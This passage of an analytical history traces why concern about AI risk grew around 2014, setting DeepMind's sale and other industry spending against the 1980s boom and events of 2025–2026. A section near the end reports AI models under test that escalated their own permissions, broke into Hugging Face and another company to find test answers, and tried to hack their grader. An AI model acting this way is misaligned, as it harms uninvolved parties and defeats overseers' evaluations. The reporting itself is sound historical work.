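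Companies contributed less than one might expect. At the end of 2016, almost three years after Google promised it an ethics board, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived. AI Impacts very roughly estimates industry's costs at $300,000 per researcher, and warns that a researcher's move from a poorly paid nonprofit to OpenAI could appear as a tenfold increase in spending even if the researcher did no more work.

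### One timeline

The table lists the main events side by side, including DeepMind's fuller Atari paper, which covered 49 games and appeared in Nature in February 2015.

| Date | Research and books | Company moves | Warnings and responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2012 | Li announces the ImageNet result | | Cambridge announces its centre |
| December 2012 | | Hinton holds his auction in secret | |
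| March 2013 | | Google's purchase of Hinton's company becomes public, without a price | |
| December 2013 | First Atari paper | Facebook announces its laboratory | |
| January 2014 | | Google buys DeepMind, and newspapers report a price | Reporters find Legg's 2011 interview |
| April–May 2014 | | Baidu hires Ng | Article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek |
| June 2014 | | | Musk on CNBC |
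| July 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | | |
| August–December 2014 | | | Musk's tweet, MIT remarks and email to Edge; Hawking on the BBC |
| January 2015 | | | Open letter; Gates on Reddit |
| February 2015 | Second Atari paper, in Nature | | |
| May 2015 | | | The Economist's cover story |
| December 2015 | | OpenAI launches with a $1 billion pledge | |

Timing rules out some possible causes. The Nature paper followed nearly all the warnings, including Gates's. Bostrom's book came too late to have prompted the scientists' article or the CNBC interview, although its ideas were available in his earlier papers. The remaining possible causes came close together. DeepMind showed its Pong program at the same workshop where Zuckerberg promoted Facebook's laboratory, and Google bought DeepMind within seven weeks. The scientists' article appeared less than three months after that. An author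 writing in April 2014 could have been responding to the Pong result, the purchase, both or neither.

If the results explanation were right, researchers would have become concerned first and others would have followed. This mostly did not happen. Russell found the Atari program shocking, but LeCun and Ng rejected the warnings, and in January 2014 Bengio told the public not to worry. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) observed that the prominent people who feared for humanity's survival came "mostly from outside of computer science", and they thought the field had made "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence. Many leading researchers did sign the open letter, but only after Hawking and Musk had spoken, and its only request was for research. The record still fits a weaker version of the explanation, in which the results impressed outsiders more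 than they impressed the people who had produced them.

The argument explanation predicts that concern would not depend on events in industry. This fits Price, Tallinn and Legg, who were all worried before the first purchase. The explanation fits the timing of wider concern less well. Good published his argument in the 1960s, and in 2003 Bostrom published his paper on a machine that turns the world into paperclips, but neither attracted eminent outsiders on the scale of 2014. *Superintelligence* presented the argument better, and Musk and Gates both recommended it, but something else must explain why a long academic book by an Oxford philosopher found so many readers that summer.

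As the access explanation predicted, private contact made some people concerned at scattered dates before the public heard anything. Only a few people were affected this way, but they had unusual influence. Timelines Wiki names Thiel and Tallinn as key funders of AI safety before 2013, and Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy afterwards. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk had all invested in DeepMind, but Thiel and Tallinn were probably interested in AI safety before they invested, so only Musk clearly learned of the danger from the company.

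If the spending explanation is right, concern should have followed purchases and spread among people in business. The four company moves allow a rough test because the public learned different things from each.

| Company move | Sum reported | Safety condition reported | What it led people to discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google buys Hinton's company | None | None | Better search; a joke about Skynet |
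| Facebook opens its laboratory | None | None | Recruitment and personal data |
| Google buys DeepMind | $400 million or more | An ethics board | Extinction, jobs, privacy and robots |
| Baidu hires Ng | $300 million | None | A contest between companies |

Baidu's case is the most useful because its $300 million was a large sum for a famous scientist's field, yet it led people to talk about competition between companies rather than extinction. People talked about extinction in DeepMind's case, where a large sum came with an ethics board and a founder who had already called AI the greatest risk of the century. Four cases are far too few to be sure, but they suggest that the price drew reporters to DeepMind and that the founders gave them something alarming to write about.

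### Spending as a channel for results

The research results led to the spending, although we have so far treated the two as competing explanations. The ImageNet result caused the auction, and Google, Facebook and Baidu wanted researchers because deep learning was promising. Even if a newspaper reader became concerned because of the DeepMind sale, the research was the earlier cause. We should therefore ask how much of the results' effect reached people through the spending.

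A specialist could read the Atari paper and see that one learning method worked on seven games. Few executives or editors could have judged whether that was important. But anyone could understand the price paid for DeepMind as a sign of its importance, especially since the buyer had seen the program. This helps explain why reporters turned to DeepMind after the sale and not after the paper. Subjects like this usually reached the public as company news anyway. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites a study by Chuan, Tsai and Cho of five large American newspapers, which found that business and technology dominated AI coverage between 2009 and 2018.

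Readers could infer from DeepMind's price that it had something valuable, but not what its program could do, how far it was from human ability or whether it was dangerous. Even a perfectly informed buyer's price would not have reflected the danger to everyone else, because a buyer pays for what it expects to gain, not for harm that others may suffer.

### Two counterfactuals

If the ImageNet and Atari results had been the same but Google and Facebook had hired the researchers one by one on private contracts, there would have been no auction, no purchase of DeepMind and no price in the newspapers.

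Most of the famous warnings would probably have come without the bidding. Hawking had already joined the Cambridge centre's board, Musk had been worried since his lunch with Hassabis, and Bostrom must have largely finished his book by January 2014. The scientists would have had to drop or soften their phrase about unprecedented investments, but their argument did not depend on it. DeepMind's founders, however, could not have made an ethics board a condition of its sale. Reporters would have had no reason to look for Legg's interview that winter, and would have come to the subject a few months later, through Hawking and Musk.

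OpenAI is harder to judge. Altman and Musk feared that Google would control AGI, and they could have feared this no matter how Google had acquired the researchers, since Musk knew Hassabis and Page personally. But Musk would have had less reason to insist on announcing $1 billion if there had been no public record of large sums.

Microsoft came close to this quiet case. It built a large deep-learning staff without a celebrated purchase, and none of the prominent warnings mentioned its hiring. The ten months after Google announced its purchase of Hinton's company are another partial example, because no price was public and outsiders showed little alarm. They are an imperfect test because the Atari result appeared only near the end of that period.

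A high price alone did not make anyone think of superintelligence. Google paid far more for Nest than the $650 million it spent on DeepMind, and Facebook paid far more for WhatsApp, but people discussed thermostats, privacy and market share. People could associate DeepMind's price with superintelligence because the company described its more general technology as "general-purpose" algorithms, and because Good's argument had already given them a reason to think that a general learning machine might improve itself.

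An invented example shows why the two counterfactuals can seem to conflict over how much spending mattered. In it, 40 of 100 executives took AI risk seriously by 2015. With the same results but quiet hiring, 30 would have done so. With neither the results nor the spending, 10 would have done so, and the same 10 if companies had spent the money on thermostats. The results therefore persuaded 30 executives, 20 directly and 10 through the spending they caused. Spending accounted for a third of this change, but it would have persuaded nobody without the results.

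The share of people who needed to see the spending before taking AI risk seriously is unknown and surely differed between groups. It was probably close to zero among those who gave the famous warnings, because most of them had private contacts or an earlier interest. It was probably larger among reporters, who wrote about DeepMind's fears in the week of the sale. There is almost no evidence either way for executives who never spoke publicly.

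### What others say drove the growth of AI safety

Historians, sociologists and participants have offered several explanations of how AI safety became a field. None of them puts the corporate bidding first.

Participants tend to credit Bostrom. Jan Leike, who later headed OpenAI's safety work, wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that *Superintelligence* "gave the topic credibility" because it was well researched and carefully written. He thought that Yudkowsky and, more importantly, Bostrom had brought long-term safety concerns into the mainstream media. AI Impacts likewise describes fast growth "since the publication" of the book. But its figures begin in 2014, so there is no earlier growth rate to compare, and they would look much the same if the DeepMind sale had started the growth. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*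 (2019) gives a similar chronology of people and publications, from the Cambridge centre through Bostrom's book and Musk's warning to the open letter and Musk's $10 million.

Others credit both the book and technical progress. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, argues that attention from *Superintelligence* and from the "deep learning revolution" together attracted talent and funding. Burden adds that deep learning also helped apart from publicity, by giving researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like, so they could run experiments where earlier work had been mostly theoretical. Horvitz credits results more directly. His essay in Science, *AI, People, and Society*, traces the excitement about AI to surprising jumps in the accuracy of deep learning, and says that fears of superintelligence tempered it. As a Microsoft researcher, he could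 judge those results himself, without having to rely on what companies paid for researchers.

Several academic papers link the rise of AI safety to the use of AI in everyday products. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, say that the unforeseen effects of mass adoption brought the subject to public notice, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the field's formal beginnings to the mid-2010s, "as AI systems were being adopted in practice". *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) also cites older worries about a technological singularity. Corporate money could have played some part in these accounts, since the companies hired researchers to build such products. But it would then have mattered because of the products it funded, and would have had the same effect if nobody had known how much the companies paid.

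Sociologists and critics do emphasise money, but they mean donations. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that grew from the early 2000s through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. Wealthy donors helped the community expand, especially in 2022. *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites Gebru and Torres, who trace the field's ideas to a group of overlapping ideologies and ultimately to eugenics. Whether or not that genealogy is right, the community helps explain why organisations were ready to receive Musk's money in 2015, though it explains less well why Musk and Hawking began to warn the public in 2014 rather than five years earlier.

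All these writers may have overlooked the bidding because participants remember the books and meetings that mattered to them, and critics study the participants. Timelines Wiki cites two news stories about DeepMind's ethics board among its hundreds of references, but its summary of 2014 mentions Bostrom's book, new organisations, Musk, Hawking and the film Ex Machina, and not DeepMind's sale. For 2023, it says that an "arms race" between companies raised the profile of both AI and its critics, so its editors were willing to credit competition when they thought it had mattered.

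How much credibility AI safety had gained by 2016 is also open to dispute. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned philosophers' fears into five research problems, such as stopping a system from earning its reward by cheating. But in *Diary of a Doomer*, a series of posts on LessWrong, an AI researcher who has argued about the risk for 12 years recalls that his field widely criticised *Superintelligence* and later accepted a "sanitized" version of AI safety that left out extinction. In his experience, professors began coming to him with serious fears of extinction only after large language models had shown them that the problems were real.

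## Two other AI booms compared: the 1980s and 2025–2026

The purchases and hires of 2013 and 2014 are too few to show whether heavy spending on AI usually brings alarm about AI, so this section compares them with two other booms. In the 1980s, companies and governments spent large sums on AI and were mostly disappointed. In 2025, Meta offered individual researchers several times what Google had paid for Hinton's whole company. A year later, more than a thousand people who build AI asked for ways to slow it down.

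### Expert systems and Japan's project

Most of the AI programs that companies bought in the 1980s were expert systems, which imitate a specialist's decisions with a large collection of if–then rules. An engineer interviewed the specialist and wrote the rules down one at a time. The program's inference engine worked out which rules applied to a given case. XCON, the best-known commercial system, applied thousands of these rules to customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. For example, if an order included a certain disk drive and the cabinet had no free slot, a rule might add a second cabinet. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

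In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could draw many logical inferences at once. The ministry planned to spend about $850 million and hoped for machines that could hold conversations, translate languages and reason as people do. Other governments soon followed. The US Department of Defense spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, and Britain funded a national programme.

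Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* calls the 1980s boom a "government-funded AI bubble", but companies also spent more than $1 billion on AI in 1985 alone, most of it on their own AI departments. That is over $2 billion in 2014 money, more than three times what Google paid for DeepMind. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988. Skilled people were scarce, and *A History of AI* describes companies setting up AI groups with staff who had read one book and attended a one-day tutorial.

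Universities complained about losing people to industry then, as they did again in 2013. Around 1980, many of the best programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory left for Symbolics, a company that sold computers designed for AI work. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading researcher on expert systems, co-founded a company to sell them. Heads of American computer-science departments warned that industry was hurting itself by hiring the professors and doctoral students who would have trained the next generation. But their warnings were about computing as a whole and began before expert systems were a large business, so AI was only part of the cause.

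### What people feared in the 1980s

The Japanese project did alarm people in the United States, but mostly about Japan. In their widely read 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in computing as it had in cars and electronics. Baidu's $300 million had a similar effect in 2014, when reporters wrote about a contest between companies and people again treated a large sum as a sign of who might win.

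People also worried about jobs, including professional ones, because expert systems copied specialists. The Strategic Computing Initiative raised a third fear. The Defense Department wanted a vehicle that drove itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American campaign group, objected that nobody should trust such programs in a nuclear crisis. This comes closest to a fear of losing control, but the campaigners were worried that the programs were brittle and would fail in situations their programmers had not foreseen, whereas Good and later Bostrom worried about machines that were too clever.

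In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that then escapes human control and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his military chiefs whether that could really happen. Their inquiries led to a presidential directive on computer security the following year, which addressed the threat from intruders but not the computer's own behaviour.

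Good's argument had been in print since 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge gave magazine readers a version of it in 1983. But there is little trace of any group of executives or eminent scientists campaigning on it during the boom. Fast and Horvitz found that fear of losing control of AI appeared much less often in New York Times articles in the 1980s than later, but their count starts only in 1986, and people may have worried privately without the newspaper reporting it.

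*A History of AI* recounts that experienced AI researchers feared a different disaster, in which excessive expectations would lead to disappointment. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott opened a session called "The Dark Ages of AI" by describing their "deep unease". The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, once ordinary desktop machines were good enough to replace them, and the Fifth Generation project ended as a commercial failure. Senator compares that boom with the present one in *Implications for AI Research* and observes that commercial potential drives such booms and that the busts also cut research funding.

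The bust that followed the 1980s boom makes DeepMind's price weaker evidence of AI's power. The buyers in 1985 included large computer makers that employed AI researchers, and many of them still overestimated what expert systems would do. Investors who remembered this had reason to give less weight to what Google paid for DeepMind in 2014.

### What had changed by 2014

The 1980s are good evidence that heavy spending on AI is not enough to make influential people take AI risk seriously. But they are only one case, and an awkward comparison, because much of the money came from governments and the rest was spread across hundreds of companies. Newspapers never had a single startling price for 50 people to report. The closest equivalent was Japan's $850 million. Four other differences could explain why DeepMind's price led to talk of extinction when Japan's spending had not.

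| | 1980s | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| How the systems improved | Engineers wrote more rules | Networks learned from data |
| What the seller wanted | Customers | AGI, with an ethics board as a condition of sale |
| Who made the argument about control | A few scattered writers | Institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and California |
| Wealthy backers of that argument | None of note | Tallinn, Thiel and Musk |

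The change in method made Good's argument easier to believe. The approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability, according to another column in Communications of the ACM. An expert system contained the knowledge its engineers had typed in and improved when they added more, so it was hard to imagine one getting ahead of them. DeepMind's Atari program, by contrast, had learned to play Breakout on its own. The contrast is not absolute, because in the early 1980s the researcher Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, but it was a laboratory curiosity and no large company bought it.

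Ambition probably mattered less than the table suggests, because Japan's ministry had also spoken of machines that reason like people. DeepMind's founders differed in demanding protection against their own product. The institutes and their backers mattered in a more practical way, since a reporter who wanted to know why anyone would ask for an ethics board could call someone at Oxford, while a reporter in 1984 had nobody obvious to call.

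All four factors changed between the two booms, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The Cold War may also have mattered, since people who expected a nuclear war had less attention for a hypothetical machine.

### The pay offers of 2025 and 2026

The next round of bidding came when these four conditions were more or less in place, apart from the safety terms. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta is the new name of Facebook's parent company, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. To staff the lab, Zuckerberg made offers far larger than those of 2013.

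The best-documented offer went to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher with his own start-up. Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush* (2025) relays a New York Times report that Meta first offered him $125 million in cash and stock. After he declined, Zuckerberg personally doubled the offer to $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year. Deitke asked his peers for advice and accepted. The final offer was more than five times the $44 million price of Hinton's company, before adjusting for inflation.

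Ruoming Pang, who had led the development of Apple's AI models, reportedly got more than $200 million from Meta. He left for OpenAI after seven months, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026), which draws on a report in The Information. OpenAI did not disclose its offer. Its employees earned about $1.5 million a year in salary and shares, according to the Wall Street Journal, so Meta's largest packages were exceptional even in this market.

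These sums come from leaks and overstate what Meta paid out. A four-year package normally pays in instalments, so someone who leaves after seven months gives up most of it. Much of the money was also in shares. In March 2026 Meta offered its top executives stock options for the first time, in packages that a company spokesperson called a "big bet". The Standard's *Meta boosts top executives' pay with stock options* reports that even the cheapest options required the share price to rise by at least 88.2%.

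Yann LeCun, whom Zuckerberg had recruited in 2013 as his first star researcher, left Meta at the end of 2025, one of a steady stream of departures, according to Observer. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, was by then running Meta's AI work. LeCun had spent years rejecting warnings about AI, and his public complaint was about Wang's lack of research experience.

Commentators mostly compared the offers with sport, as Peter Lee had done with his quarterback comparison. Newser pointed out that the basketball player Stephen Curry's latest contract was worth $35 million less than Deitke's. The Bloomberg columnist Kurt Wagner asked whether anyone was worth $200 million. He expected the gold rush to be short, partly because AI was supposed to eventually do the work itself. He wrote this without alarm, which is striking because AI building better AI is the central step in Good's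 argument.

A few articles cannot represent the whole press, and warnings about superintelligence continued. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The statement came a few months after Meta's hiring, which would fit the spending explanation, but neither condition concerns spending.

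Some US Democrats reacted directly to the AI industry's spending, focusing on energy and political influence. An article on the website of US Representative Lieu's office reports that a senior Democrat called in June 2026 for a freeze on building data centres. Another Democrat, Greg Casar, said that his party "absolutely cannot let the AI money silence us".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 people outside the laboratories learned that an AI system under test had affected an uninvolved company by doing something its makers had not asked for. OpenAI had been measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could attack software. The unreleased model was less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises OpenAI's account. The models found a flaw, unknown to the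 software's makers, in a server that stores copies of downloads. They gave themselves wider permissions, reached a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, might hold the answers to the test.

They then broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". The incident at OpenAI had moved Altman, who wanted a Manhattan Project for AI in 2015, towards slowing down.

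### The employees' letter

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic.

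They gave two reasons. The first is that the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", which might push progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The second is that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The text doesn't mention Hugging Face or any sum of money.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* nevertheless presented the letter as coming days after the break-in. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who signed it, introduced it in his newsletter with "After the warning shots come the pleas" (Clark). The organisers had probably started earlier, since collecting a thousand signatures at rival companies takes time. Anthropic's endorsement cited its own research from June, *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the company was handing a growing share of AI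 development to AI systems.

In their own comments, the signatories mainly cited AI's capabilities. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years measuring what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock". Dawn Song of Meta cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. One was ExploitGym, which OpenAI's models had been trying to beat when they broke out, so it is hard to tell whether she was responding to the capabilities or the incident. But an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy said "recent events" had shown that alignment, the work of making AI pursue what people intend, needed more resources.

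*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out and hack companies, while signatories could mean machines that replace humanity. The post also cites a rough count by Andrew Trask, who found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. The letter therefore shows what many senior people were willing to say in public, but not what most employees thought.

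### Amodei's essay and the role of money

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must actually slow the improvement of their models (Amodei, 2026). He says two things convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in, in which agents attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program that graded them.

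He concedes that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. His case depends on imagining a similar but more capable swarm, which he fears could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He offers no calculation for that period. So he still needed an argument to get from observed misconduct to catastrophe, though a shorter one than Hawking and his co-authors needed in 2014.

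Amodei also explains that he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet deceive or carry out attacks in any serious way, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. His history fits the results explanation too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls joining the field in 2014 because of progress he had seen, and soon coming to understand the risks. He does not mention what Google had paid for DeepMind that year. He was already arguing from capabilities before the break-in. In June he had pointed out, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that within four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

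In these warnings, money is a reason why nobody would stop, and no longer a clue to what companies expected or a cause of progress. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and in January, according to Quartz, he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". The signatories' competitive pressure is partly commercial too.

Money also made the warnings harder for some readers to believe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning it and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions readers who took Amodei's essay for a marketing ploy ahead of that sale. An unnamed researcher had made a similar charge about DeepMind's ethics board in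 2014, when far less money was involved.

Alberto gives three reasons why readers were receptive to the essay. An Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning, the summer's hacks had made the danger feel real, and two American companies were far enough ahead that they seemed able to slow down without losing their lead. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support. President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Both objections were about who would lead, as American worries about Japan had been in 1983.

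The break-in seems to have changed minds more than it created new concerns. The blogger thezvi had long thought AI could be fatal but had opposed forcing companies to slow down. After the break-in, he wrote that OpenAI might need to stop and fix its models. In August he wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had grown far more alarmed as the details came out. Most of them already followed the subject closely.

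The people who wrote and signed the 2026 warnings did not need spending as evidence. A chief scientist could see what the laboratory's own models could do without inferring it from a colleague's pay. Outsiders were better placed as well, because they could read about how the models had behaved, which, unlike spending, is direct evidence about how dangerous they are.

Spending was still necessary in another sense, because it paid for the researchers and computers that produced those models. It had also been in the news for so long that nobody can say how the public would have received the same warnings without it. In January 2014, outsiders had no break-in to examine, only a program that played Atari games, an old interview with a founder and the price of DeepMind's sale.
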